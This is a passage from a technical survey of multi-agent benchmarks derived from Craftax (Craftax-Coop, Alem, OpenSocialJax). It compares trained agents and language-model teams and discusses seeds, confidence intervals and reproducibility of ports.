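where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of it. The result is 5 if everyone cleans equally and 1 if one agent does everything. It fell over the trials for every model but one. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 the total amount of cleaning stayed high, so their agents were probably dividing the work. For GPT-6 Sol and three others, both cleaning and scores fell, because agents that had seen others clean decided to rely on them.

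In OpenHarvest, every team ate the orchard bare before the trial ended, even when its agents knew the rules. GPT-6 Sol's agents had discovered 78% of the apple values by the end and Claude Opus 5.5's had discovered 76%, but Claude's agents ate 72% of their apples at the best stage, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Sol's. Claude's agents also waited longer for trees to recover, and averaged 13.5 points per trial to GPT-6 Sol's 10.2. The other models averaged between 8.3 and 9.3.

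Guo and colleagues then formed teams of five different models. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning when others stopped. The team did better than every single-model team except Claude's, but Claude's own score fell and the models that cleaned least gained most. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, writing that this was "futile" once rivals stripped every patch.

This difference fits the incentives. In a separate test with GPT-6 Luna, an agent in OpenHarvest always earned more by being selfish, however many others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, a lone cleaner among selfish agents earned more than it would have by joining them, because no apples grew unless someone cleaned. Claude's cleaning may therefore have been partly self-interested, and eating quickly was a reasonable response to instructions that counted only its own points. The models failed to keep the orchard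 from collapsing, but they may still have understood the dilemma.

The results come from three episodes per game, with agents that use written notes instead of training. Although OpenSocialJax runs in JAX, Guo and colleagues leave it to future work to use reinforcement learning to train agents that can adapt to its hidden rules.

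## Teams in open worlds: Craftax-Coop and Alem

SMAX and Overcooked require agents to plan at most a few hundred steps ahead. A team would need tens of thousands of steps to finish Craftax, and would have to feed, arm and protect its members throughout. A few benchmarks put groups of agents into worlds of this kind. Of these, Craftax-Coop and Alem demand the most teamwork, and both derive from Craftax.

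### Many players in one world

The oldest of these worlds is Neural MMO, modeled on massively multiplayer online games, where a large population shares one lasting world. *Neural MMO* (2019) introduced it with many agents foraging and fighting on randomly generated maps. Researchers could later define their own tasks and change the rules, and *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) used this to study exploration, skill learning and population size. The competition in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) placed 128 agents in 16 teams around the edge of a new 128-by-128-cell map. Teams gathered resources, trained eight skills, traded, fought computer-controlled characters for gold and equipment, and fought each other. The software can support more than 1,000 agents.

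In Neural MMO, most of the difficulty comes from the other players. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with Craftax, where the world itself is hard and a few agents have to overcome it together.

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) took a first step in that direction in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*. They put four agents into Craftax-Classic, which has only the surface world and 22 achievements. Each agent collects its own points, and if two agents try to mine the same block in the same step, the game picks one at random. Training for 100 million steps took less than an hour on one data-centre GPU. An earlier version, which Ye and Jaques presented in *An Efficient Open World Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took about an hour on an Nvidia T4, a much weaker card.

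The team mainly wanted to know whether agents learn by watching better players. They trained experts with IPPO, then trained a new agent among them and measured its *cultural transmission*:

$$CT=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's average number of achievements. $A_{\text{full}}$ is the new agent's average if it can always see the experts, $A_{\text{half}}$ if it sees them only for the first 50 steps of an episode, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ if it never sees them. The result was −0.056, with an error of 0.083, so seeing the experts made no measurable difference. Adding a training signal that had encouraged social learning in earlier work did not change this.

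Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are poor at learning from others, but a simpler explanation is possible. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements and the agent that could not see them averaged 15.44, so there was almost nothing left to learn from them. Even an agent that matched the experts would have scored only 0.025, far less than the error. The experiment therefore could not have detected social learning in the final scores. A fair test would need much better experts or a much shorter training budget.

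The agents helped each other unintentionally. Ye and colleagues recorded which agent placed each crafting table and found that agents used their own tables less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if four agents chose tables at random. Placing a second table earns no points, so agents benefit from using one already nearby. Agents in a group scored about the same overall as agents alone, but more often reached harder achievements such as placing a furnace and collecting coal.

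Changing the incentives lowered the scores. When all four agents shared one reward, they stayed closer together but unlocked fewer achievements, probably because of the credit assignment problem. When agents earned a point for attacking another player and lost half a point for being attacked, they stayed further apart and also unlocked fewer achievements. A bonus for staying within sight of each other brought them together, but they scored fewer points elsewhere. This small experiment doesn't support the hope of some researchers that competition will push agents towards more complex behaviour, as in Neural MMO.

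### Craftax with three professions

Al Omari and colleagues extended the full nine-floor Craftax game in two steps. The first, Craftax-MA, keeps the rules and allows any number of agents, with individual or shared rewards. The number of creatures grows with the number of agents, and the score is the average reward per agent as a percentage of the usual 226 points.

Al Omari and colleagues trained MAPPO with memory for a billion steps, using three training seeds for each setting. Every team scored below 15%, slightly less than PPO-RNN playing alone in Craftax (15.3%). With a shared reward, the score fell as the team grew. The fall was smaller with individual rewards, which suggests a credit assignment problem. Even with individual rewards, agents in larger teams collected food, water and stone less often. Al Omari and colleagues attribute this to competition for resources, although agents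 that die sooner would also collect less.

A single player can finish Craftax, so nothing in Craftax-MA forces agents to cooperate. Craftax-Coop does, by giving each of three agents a profession:

- The *miner* alone can make pickaxes, make and place torches, and place stone. The team needs pickaxes for stone and ore, torches for the dark floors, and stone to wall in a sleeping teammate.
- The *forager* alone can hunt animals, drink from lakes and fountains, and plant and harvest crops. It can also carry more food and water than the others.
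- The *warrior* deals double damage and alone can make stone swords and better ones. It also collects bows and makes arrows.

The agents depend on each other from the start, since the miner and the warrior will die of thirst unless the forager supplies them. An agent can use an action to request an item, and its teammates can see the request for ten steps. A teammate that has the item can hand it over at any distance. Agents can trade only raw materials, food and water, so a warrior that needs a diamond sword has to request diamonds from the miner and then make the sword itself.

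Agents can also hit each other by accident. A dead agent keeps its possessions, and a teammate can revive it with one point of health by walking up to it. The episode ends only when all three are dead at the same time.

The whole team shares every reward, and each agent can earn points for the same achievement. The team can earn at most 581 points, rather than 678 (three times Craftax's 226), because professions prevent some agents from earning some achievements. For example, a warrior can never earn the point for making a stone pickaxe.

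Craftax-MA and Craftax-Coop run fast enough for long experiments. On one L40S data-centre GPU, 250 million steps of IPPO took 57 minutes with four agents in Craftax-MA and 52 minutes with three in Craftax-Coop. At that speed, a billion steps of Craftax-Coop would take about three and a half hours.

### Trading more and scoring less

Al Omari and colleagues compared MAPPO, IPPO and PQN on Craftax-Coop for a billion steps, again with three training seeds. PQN is a form of Q-learning for many parallel environments, and they combined it with VDN, which sums the agents' individual value estimates. MAPPO learned fastest at first but finished lowest, although the three final scores were close and three seeds are too few to be sure of the order.

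MAPPO's agents traded the most but scored the fewest points. Its warriors learned to make stone swords, which require stone from the miner. IPPO's warriors made them less often, and PQN's never did. Trading earns nothing by itself, and a stone sword is worth very few of the 581 points, so MAPPO's teamwork added little to its score. MAPPO was also at a slight disadvantage in the comparison because its centralised value estimate takes so much memory that the researchers had to run fewer copies of the game in parallel.

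Al Omari and colleagues watched the trained agents and saw that most died of hunger and thirst. They tried adding a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water an agent gains and a penalty of 0.1 for each unit it loses. Returns rose noticeably with this change. An agent can carry only a limited amount, so it cannot collect the reward endlessly.

A rough calculation suggests why such a small reward matters. In Alem, which builds on Craftax-Coop, a character loses a unit of food and of water every 20 to 30 steps. A full supply of nine units lasts about 225 steps, after which the character begins to lose health. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 225 steps away counts for about a tenth of an immediate one. Learning is even harder for the forager, because the health at stake belongs to a teammate.

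After five billion training steps, MAPPO scored only about two percentage points higher than after one billion, and fewer than 2% of episodes reached the Gnomish Mines, the third of the nine floors. Al Omari and colleagues describe this as a failure of exploration, but poor fighting in the Dungeon, which kept single agents out of the Mines, is probably at least as important a cause. A team of three with a specialised warrior should find those fights easier, though the agents apparently have not yet learned to use that advantage.

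### Alem: joint tasks that change every episode

In Craftax-Coop, the professions create the same needs in every world. The miner always supplies the warrior, so a team can learn that routine once and repeat it. Tessera and colleagues built Alem to vary the need for cooperation. They released the first version in June 2026 and have since revised it.

Alem keeps the nine floors, the three professions and the trading system. It adds joint tasks, which the program distributes anew in each episode over blocks of wood, stone and ore, creatures and building sites. By default, one eligible block in four carries such a task. There are two kinds:

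- In a *synchronous* task, two or three agents must stand on different sides of the same target, face it, and act in the same step. Some of these tasks are all-or-nothing and yield nothing to a lone agent. Others are soft, so that one agent can try alone but several earn a bonus.
- In a *handover*, one agent starts the work and another must finish it within a limited number of steps. At a building site, a missed deadline returns the materials to the agent who began.

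The hardest tasks in Alem require both cooperation and long preparation. Diamond tools require a special forge, which takes ten stone, three iron and two coal to build. At least two agents must then make the same item there in the same step. Agents in Alem can also send each other messages, which Craftax-Coop does not allow.

Professions in Alem are less strict than in Craftax-Coop. Any agent may attempt any job, but specialists always succeed, while other agents succeed only some of the time. A single parameter, $\alpha$, sets both the non-specialists' chance of success and the difficulty of the joint tasks. Tessera and colleagues use 0.3 for Easy, 0.6 for Medium and 0.9 for Hard.

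| Quantity | Formula | Easy ($\alpha=0.3$) | Hard ($\alpha=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a joint task needs the whole team | $\alpha$ | 30% | 90% |
| Handover window in steps, lower end | $\max(3,\lceil 12(1-\alpha)\rceil)$ | 9 | 3 |
| Handover window in steps, upper end | $\max(6,\lceil 24(1-\alpha)\rceil)$ | 17 | 6 |
| Chance that a lone attempt at a soft task fails | $\alpha$ | 30% | 90% |
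| Chance that a non-specialist succeeds | $1-\alpha$ | 70% | 10% |

The brackets mean rounding up. On Easy, $12\times0.7=8.4$ becomes 9. On Hard, $12\times0.1=1.2$ becomes 2, so the minimum of 3 applies. A warrior trying to make a pickaxe needs an average of 1.4 attempts on Easy and 10 on Hard, so on Hard it is usually better to ask the miner.

Raising $\alpha$ doesn't change the map or the number of joint tasks, so researchers can test a team on the same world at several levels of difficulty. But $\alpha$ changes everything in the table at once. If a team does worse on Hard, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether it missed its handovers or failed to get all three agents to the same place.

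Alem has 93 achievements, 27 of them for coordination. The coordination achievements are worth up to 159 points and the others up to 217, for a total of 376. Tessera and colleagues report the percentage earned in each group and overall. By default, agents earn their own rewards, and only those who take part in a joint task receive its bonus, which eases credit assignment. The main text describes the score as an average over the agents, but in an appendix each achievement counts once if any agent unlocks it, so anyone comparing a new result should check which rule the code applies.

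The researchers applied the diagnostics of Tessera and colleagues to trained policies to check that the additions make agents depend on one another. Every signal, such as how well one agent's information predicts a teammate's action, was strongest in full Alem.

### Four criteria and who chose them

Tessera and colleagues compare Alem with other multi-agent environments on four criteria. *Long horizon* means rewards can be delayed by hundreds or thousands of steps. *Bounded open-endedness* means a large but finite set of goals. *Explicit coordination* means the game contains identifiable joint tasks. *Difficulty control* means a setting or protocol makes coordination harder.

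| Environment | Long horizon | Bounded open-endedness | Explicit coordination | Difficulty control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, SMACv2, SMAX | no | no | partly | no |
| Overcooked, OvercookedV2 | no | no | partly | no |
| Hanabi | no | no | partly | no |
| Melting Pot | partly | no | partly | no |
| Concordia (social simulations) | no | no | partly | no |
| HECOGrid (cooperative grid tasks) | no | no | yes | yes |
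| GPUDrive (traffic) | no | no | no | no |
| Neural MMO | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Multi-agent Craftax-Classic (Ye and colleagues) | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Craftax-Coop | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Alem | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only Alem meets all four criteria, which is unsurprising because its designers chose them and judged the entries. The table fairly describes what Alem adds, but other criteria would favour other games. Neural MMO can hold over a thousand agents and pits teams against each other, and Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Alem's standard test has none of these features.

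Some of the ratings are also debatable. A single number, much like $\alpha$, controls SMACv2's optional limit on which teammates can see an enemy, so SMACv2 could reasonably be rated "partly" in the last column. Craftax-Coop is rated "partly" for explicit coordination because the need to cooperate is the same in every episode, even though its players cannot survive for long without each other.

### Language models against trained agents

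Tessera and colleagues trained four algorithms on Alem for a billion steps each: IPPO, MAPPO, PQN with VDN, and HyperMARL-IPPO. HyperMARL-IPPO uses an additional network to generate separate weights for each agent, which helps agents take on different roles. A billion-step run takes under two days on one GPU, considerably longer than in Craftax-Coop because Alem has more rules and larger observations. The developers offer 120 trained agents for download on alem-world's *Alem RL Baselines* page, covering the four algorithms, three difficulties, two budgets (100 million and a billion steps) and five training seeds.

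They also tested 13 language models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta without any training in the game. Three copies of the same model formed a team. At each step, every copy received the rules, a text description of its surroundings, a list of possible actions, and its last eight observations and actions. It then chose one action, and could also broadcast a short message and keep private notes on a scratchpad. The GPT and Gemini models played only 10 episodes per difficulty because of their cost, while the open models played 20.

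Two other players provide scores for comparison. One is a handwritten script that sees the entire world, controls all three agents, and simulates the next step before acting. The other is a team of three of the paper's authors, who shared a keyboard, could talk, and played one episode on Easy and one on Hard. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Player | Easy: base | Easy: coordination | Easy: total | Hard: base | Hard: coordination | Hard: total |
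|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of all 13 models | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Best trained agents, 100 million steps | 11.6 | 20.0 | 15.1 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Best trained agents, one billion steps | 21.0 | 22.0 | 21.4 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
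| Handwritten script | 27.1 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Three people, one episode each | 25.3 | 28.3 | 26.6 | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Language models averaged about 6% at every difficulty. Tessera and colleagues reason that most models coordinate too rarely for the difficulty of coordination to matter. But the trained agents lost more than a quarter of their total score between Easy and Hard.

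On Hard, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the coordination score of agents trained for a billion steps (17.5% against 17.6%). Gemini had read the rules and received a plain description of each nearby joint task, such as how many agents it needs and what they must do. The trained agents received the same information as symbols and had to learn their meaning from reward. This was slow on Hard, where their coordination score was only 5.6% after 100 million steps, although their base score was already close to its final level. HyperMARL-IPPO's coordination score was still rising after three billion steps, when its total score had reached 18%.

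GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score among the language models at every difficulty, but its coordination score on Hard was among the lowest. It scored significantly below Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open model, even though the game's software could read only about 62% of Gemma's replies as valid actions. GPT-5.4's agents made more trades than any other team, about 49 per episode against Gemini's 29, but they revived fallen teammates half as often. As with MAPPO in Craftax-Coop, frequent trading did not lead to success in tasks that several agents have to do together.

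#### What the hardest tasks require

The language models did better on handovers, where the second agent has a few steps to spare, than on all-or-nothing synchronous tasks. On the synchronous tasks, Gemini collected 18% of the available reward and the next-best models 9%. Construction was harder still, because agents must gather materials, develop tools and meet at the right site. Gemini collected 7% of that reward, every other language model 2% or less, and the agents trained for a billion steps nothing. Knowledge from pretraining seems to help most on tasks with so many steps that trial and error rarely completes them, though 7% is a small lead.

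The human scores probably underestimate what people can do. The three players had built the game and knew it well, but they had no practice round. They stopped the Hard episode after 455 of a possible 10,000 steps, with all three still alive. Even so, they scored more than any agent. Gemini's Hard episodes averaged about 1,140 steps, more than twice as many.

Craftax's maximum score is known to be attainable, but nobody has shown how many of Alem's 376 points a team can reach. The best result on Alem so far is the script's 31% on Easy, and the script's author tuned its priorities by trial and error on the same worlds that Tessera and colleagues used for scoring. On Hard, the script scored below both Gemini and the trained agents. It is therefore unclear how far a score of 15% is from the best achievable score.

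The models in this comparison are also older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5 systems that wrote programs for Craftax and Overcooked. Tessera and colleagues tested no Claude models, and many of the models they did test were small open ones. The 6% average is therefore not a measure of the best that language models could do by the end of 2026.

### Messages, notes and reasoning

To find out what the better teams relied on, Tessera and colleagues removed one aid at a time on Hard. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model. Gemma's reasoning can be switched off but Gemini's cannot, so they reduced Gemini's to the lowest setting.

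| Condition | Gemini: base | Gemini: coordination | Gemma: base | Gemma: coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aids | 13.8 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| No messages | 11.6 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| No scratchpad | 13.6 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 10.3 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

Without messages, Gemini and Gemma each lost more than half of their coordination score, while their base scores changed much less. Reducing their reasoning lowered both scores. Removing the scratchpad made a clear difference only to Gemini's coordination score. Gemma's base score rose slightly without it, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

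Gemini often used its notes to plan the next few steps line by line, including when a teammate would need wood. Gemma usually recorded its position and the state of its teammates, much of which the next observation would repeat. Tessera and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify 7,167 messages, notes and pieces of reasoning without telling it which model wrote each one. It found an ordered plan in 69% of Gemini's notes and 33% of Gemma's. Gemini also wrote about timing more often in its messages (36% against 22%), which matters because synchronous tasks and handovers require agents to coordinate their timing.

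These differences could plausibly explain the scores, but the classification covers only runs with all aids in place, so it does not prove that they do. The classifier also belongs to the same family as one of the two models, and nobody compared its judgements with human ones. Neither model's messages contained much discussion. Fewer than 2% included a question, and most announced what the agent was about to do, asked for help or told a teammate what to do.

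Scores also depend on how much the models are told beforehand. Given only a list of actions and achievement names, Gemma scored 7.1% on base tasks and 1.8% on coordination. A guide to survival, crafting and professions raised its base score to 10.1%, but its coordination score stayed near zero (0.7%). When Gemma also received the rules for joint tasks and a notice whenever one was in view, its coordination score rose to 8.8% and its base score fell back to 7.3%. Gemma could talk to its teammates in all three cases, but this did not lead it to discover joint tasks for itself. The standard test therefore mostly measures whether models can carry out joint tasks already described to them.

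Teamwork also lowered the base score. Agents that wait for each other at a tree have less time to look for iron. In a separate check on the same underlying world, Gemma's base score was 12.8% when it played alone, 11.4% with teammates, 10.1% with soft professions as well, and 7.3% with the joint tasks on Hard. The total drop of 43% is large, although neighbouring steps are too close to tell apart.

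Results with such teams vary greatly from run to run, so small experiments need cautious interpretation. *COOP$^2$* (2026) tests language-model teams in a multi-agent version of Crafter under several communication structures. Three GPT-5.4-mini agents that worked without messages averaged 146.8 points over five runs, with a standard deviation of 141.6.

### Teams of different models

Tessera and colleagues also formed six teams of different models and tested them on Hard. They compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each played with copies of itself. All six teams did worse on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Five did better on base tasks, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points. The two effects nearly cancelled out in the total score, so the loss of coordination would not have been visible from the total alone.

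A mixed team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models had a lower coordination score than any of the three models had when playing with its own copies. With their own copies, the models scored 17.5%, 9.5% and 8.8%, respectively. The mixed team scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% when the professions were exchanged so that Gemini was the miner. If a joint task fails whenever the weakest member fails, a mixed team should score below the average of its members, but this alone would not explain a score as low as 5.0%. The models may have had trouble with each other's ways of planning and announcing actions, and Gemini's role evidently mattered too. These results are early, as most of the teams played only ten episodes.

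On Alem's Hard setting, about nine in ten synchronous tasks need all three agents at once, so a capable agent cannot make up for weaker teammates the way Claude Opus 5.5 did in OpenCleanup.

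## Reproducibility: whether a score can be obtained twice

Several findings about Craftax-Coop and Alem rest on three training runs or ten episodes, so repeating the same experiment might give a different score. "Reproducible" can mean that rerunning the original code gives the same numbers, that a new implementation of the method or the game gives similar numbers, or that another group, using its own settings and seeds, reaches the same conclusion.

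A score and the conclusion drawn from it don't always reproduce together. When Nishimori and colleagues reran the official Craftax code, their scores differed from the 2024 scores by a few tenths of a percentage point, but they again found that RND added nothing to PPO. By contrast, prioritised level replay no longer led on Craftax when Mitsides and colleagues used another agent and a longer budget.

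### Rerunning the same code

An ordinary training program often has several hidden sources of randomness, and a researcher who forgets to fix one gets a different run each time. JAX's explicit random keys remove that risk, because one training seed can determine the starting weights, the worlds, the creatures' moves and the agent's choices.

Runs with the same keys can still give different results. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven significant digits, so the order of operations affects the result. For example, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, and subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 1. A compiler such as XLA may reorder or merge operations to save time, and it may do so differently for another chip or in a later version.

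Two teams that rebuilt Craftax ran into this problem. EnvPool's documentation traces the mismatches in its images to the last step of the daylight effect, where JAX sometimes swaps the order of two numbers in a combined multiplication and addition. The mismatches are too small to notice in an image. They appear mainly in the blue values on ARM chips and can appear in the red values on Intel-type chips.

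In the other case, the generated world itself can differ. Infatoshi's *Craftax Classic*, a proposed addition to PufferLib from April 2026, describes a C port of both Craftax games. When JAX compiled the whole reset into one CPU program, rounding could shift a terrain value by one unit in its last digit. A cell exactly on the threshold for sand can then be sand in one compiled version and something else in another, even with the same world seed.

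Small rounding differences grow during training. If rounding changed the agent's choice once in ten million actions, a billion-step run would contain about a hundred such changes. After the first, that copy of the game follows a different course, the network learns from different data, and every later choice may differ. Researchers can therefore expect to repeat a long run exactly only with the same kind of chip and the same software versions, and sometimes only with extra compiler settings. Otherwise, the rerun behaves much as if the training seed had changed, which matters little if the original team measured how much scores vary between seeds.

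### What a few seeds can show

If $n$ training runs have average score $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is large for small $n$ (4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten) because a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread as well as of the average. The formula assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. The table gives the half-width of the interval in standard deviations. The third column gives the gap needed for a standard test to distinguish two algorithms, if both have that many runs and the same spread.

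| Seeds | Half-width of the interval | Gap needed between two algorithms | Where researchers used this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 2.27 | Craftax-MA and Craftax-Coop |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.46 | Alem, trained agents |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.94 | Craftax; Alem, commercial language models |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.64 | Alem, open language models |

If an algorithm averages 15% over three runs, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, its true average could plausibly lie between 12.5% and 17.5%. With the same average and standard deviation over ten runs, the range narrows to between 14.3% and 15.7%.

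The shaded bands in published graphs can make scores look more certain than they are. Matthews and colleagues and Al Omari and colleagues both draw one standard error, $s/\sqrt n$, on each side of the average. Such a band contains the true average about 66% of the time with the first paper's ten runs, and about 58% with the second paper's three. A 95% interval would be 2.26 times as wide in the first paper and 4.30 times as wide in the second. With intervals that wide, Al Omari and colleagues' results would probably not be enough to rank MAPPO, IPPO and PQN on Craftax-Coop.

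At the reported speed for IPPO, seven more seeds would have taken only about a day on one GPU. A billion-step run in Alem can take nearly two days, though, so ten seeds of one algorithm could occupy a GPU for almost three weeks.

#### Runs, episodes and worlds

In Alem, a "seed" is a whole training run for a trained agent but a single episode for a language model that plays without training. On Hard, Tessera and colleagues report a coordination score of 17.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an interval from 13.5% to 21.5%, and 17.6% for the best trained agents, with an interval from 16.9% to 18.2%. The averages are nearly equal, but Gemini's comes from only ten episodes, so its true score could be four points higher or lower.

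With program policies, researchers can play so many episodes that this kind of uncertainty nearly disappears. Gallego tested two versions of his Craftax program, from rounds 14 and 16, on two separate sets of 2,048 worlds. The round 14 version reached the last floor in 15.1% of episodes on one set and 13.8% on the other, and the round 16 version did so in 30.2% and 31.4%. Anyone with the program can therefore expect to get nearly the same score again.

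Playing both versions in the same worlds narrowed the interval around their difference by only about 6% compared with playing them in separate worlds. Once the two programs choose different actions, the game's later random events also differ, so the two runs share little besides the map.

Testing a program in many worlds does not show whether the coding agents would write an equally good one a second time. Gallego ran the main search once but repeated the later search for compilers, the programs that turn new tasks into rules. Five independent attempts gave success rates between 70.7% and 72.1%. This is good evidence that the compiler search is repeatable, but all five attempts started from the same finished program.

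### Bootstrap intervals and rliable

The *bootstrap* gives an interval without assuming a bell curve. The program draws $n$ runs at random from the $n$ it has, allowing repeats, and records their average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages. If a benchmark has several tasks, the *stratified* version draws separately within each task, so every resample covers all of them.

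Tessera and colleagues calculate their intervals this way with rliable, a library that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues released with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). The paper recommends reporting intervals instead of single averages, and plotting the share of runs that exceed each score. It also recommends the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

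The interquartile mean is steadier than an ordinary average, but it can hide the rare discoveries that an exploration benchmark is meant to measure. If eight of ten runs score 15% and two find a way into the Gnomish Mines and score 40%, the ordinary average is 20% and the interquartile mean is 15%. For a game like Craftax, researchers should publish every run's score as well.

The bootstrap also needs enough runs to draw from. With three runs there are 27 equally likely draws, and one of them consists of the worst run three times. That draw has a 3.7% chance, more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end, so the interval stretches from the worst run to the best. If each run is equally likely to score above or below the true average, all three fall on the same side 25% of the time, and the "95%" interval then misses the true average.

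For larger numbers of runs, a normal approximation gives a real coverage of about 85% with five runs, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty. The trained agents' total on Alem's Hard setting is 15.3%, with a bootstrap interval of ±0.4 points. If that interval is based on five runs, the $t$ formula would give about ±0.6 points.

### Tuning with one seed

Researchers usually choose an algorithm's settings beforehand, using far fewer runs than in the main experiments. Matthews and colleagues tuned PPO with a single run for each value, trying five values of the discount factor $\gamma$ and keeping 0.99.

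If all five values had been equally good, the best of five single runs would still have scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average by luck. This does not inflate the published score much, because the team then trained with ten seeds, but a better value may have lost by chance. The discount factor matters in Craftax. When the agent plants, the reward for eating the plant 600 steps later is discounted to 0.2% of its value with $\gamma$ at 0.99, but to 55% with $\gamma$ at 0.999.

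The other 2024 agents then used the same settings as PPO, and Al Omari and colleagues also used them for IPPO and MAPPO. A new method that beats these baselines after careful tuning may owe part of its lead to the tuning.

Tessera and colleagues searched over settings for their trained agents on Alem, but they report only the best of four algorithms for each difficulty and budget. If the four were equally good, choosing the one with the highest average over five runs would raise the reported score by almost half the standard deviation between runs. This bias is small compared with the gap between Alem's Easy and Hard difficulties, but it matters when a language model and the trained agents differ by only a point.

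### Rebuilding the game

Scores from a reimplemented simulator are comparable with scores from the original only as far as their rules match. SMAX, which replaces StarCraft, is openly a different game from SMAC, while Craftax-Classic is meant to be the same game as Crafter.

Besides the caps on creatures and growing plants, Matthews and colleagues list one other deviation from Crafter made for JAX. Their game generates terrain from Perlin noise, while Crafter uses the similar Simplex noise. Their evidence that the worlds match is a set of side-by-side pictures from the two games, which do look alike. They do not report training an agent in one game and scoring it in the other.

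Matthews and colleagues' list of differences may also be incomplete. It leaves out the fact that Craftax-Classic worlds always contain a diamond. EnvPool's version of Craftax-Classic has a setting for this, `always_diamond`, copied from the original. Finding a diamond is one of the two achievements that PPO has most trouble with, so this makes the game slightly easier than one in which some maps have no diamond.

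#### How closely the C port matches

Ports of Craftax itself have had much stricter tests, because C code that reproduces JAX's random numbers can be compared with the original step by step. Infatoshi and a coding agent began with a C program that called the JAX game for every step. They then replaced world generation, crafting, fighting and the rest with C code, one part at a time, and checked after each replacement that the outcome had not changed.

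The final stress test used four kinds of play, including one that headed for the boss and one that got the player killed as often as possible.

| Kind of play | Worlds | Steps in each | Episodes that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 64 | 10,000 | 2,883 |
| Descending to the boss | 16 | 30,000 | 2,498 |
| Dying on purpose | 32 | 5,000 | 622 |
| Fighting | 16 | 5,000 | 355 |

Over these 1.36 million steps, rewards and observations agreed to within 0.00001 and every episode ended at the same moment. This is strong evidence of agreement, but a billion-step run is more than 700 times longer. By a common rule of thumb, if $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which would allow roughly 2,000 mismatches in a billion steps.

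People would normally train on a different build, which skips the calculations for dead creatures, including their random draws. Its random numbers therefore stop matching JAX's when the first creature dies. Infatoshi did this on purpose, and a compiler option restores the slow, matching version. Skipping dead creatures shouldn't change the rules, but a step-by-step comparison can no longer confirm that. Researchers could still train agents in one version and score them in the other, as Karten and colleagues did in the last check of their translations.

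The C port's default settings for the full game also change what an agent trains on. Generating a world takes 2.69 milliseconds, so the port makes 1,024 worlds at the start and copies one of them whenever an episode ends. Cobbe and colleagues found in Procgen that agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to do equally well on unseen ones, though Infatoshi considers 1,024 worlds plenty. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a billion steps in the JAX version would contain about a million different worlds. Agents trained in the C port need a test on new worlds before their scores are compared with the JAX ones. Turning off the stored worlds would be simpler, but it reduces training speed by about 11%.

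Gallego's program also played a C version of Craftax by Infatoshi, which may be the same code. His matching tests cover more than 15 million decisions, but they compare translations of the player, not the game. They show that his faster C++ player makes the same choices as the C one. Nobody has yet reported the program's score in the JAX game. Running it there would be an easy way to check the highest known Craftax score.

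### Which Craftax?

A benchmark's rules can change between versions, so its name alone does not identify them. Version 1.5.0 fixed the sapling bug, so a plant-eating rate from 2024 and one from 2026 may describe different games. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives one command to install the latest release and another for the newest, unreleased code, and two researchers who follow the same instructions may end up with different games. A paper can avoid this problem in one line by doing what EnvPool's developers do, which is to state that their port matches version 1.6.1 and name the exact revision of the source code.

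Even within one version, the same seed can produce different worlds. Full Craftax's symbolic variant splits its starting key once more than its image variant does, so world seed 7 can produce a different map in each.

Papers can also misstate an environment's rules. Al Omari and colleagues write that their two games keep "all 53 discrete actions from Craftax", but Craftax has 43. Matthews and colleagues list them, numbered 0 to 42, and EnvPool's port also has 43. The multi-agent games add actions of their own, such as asking a teammate for an item. The 53 may include some of these, but that is a guess.

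Another mistake, about the episode limit in full Craftax, could do more damage. Matthews and colleagues give the limit as 100,000 steps, but their appendix on unsupervised environment design gives it as 10,000, which is the limit in Craftax-Classic. Gallego's program played episodes of about 48,000 steps on average, so a version of the game rebuilt with the 10,000-step limit would cut off its best episodes long before the end. The environment-design experiments themselves used a limit of 4,096 steps. This hardly affected agents that died early, but stronger agents would need a new protocol.

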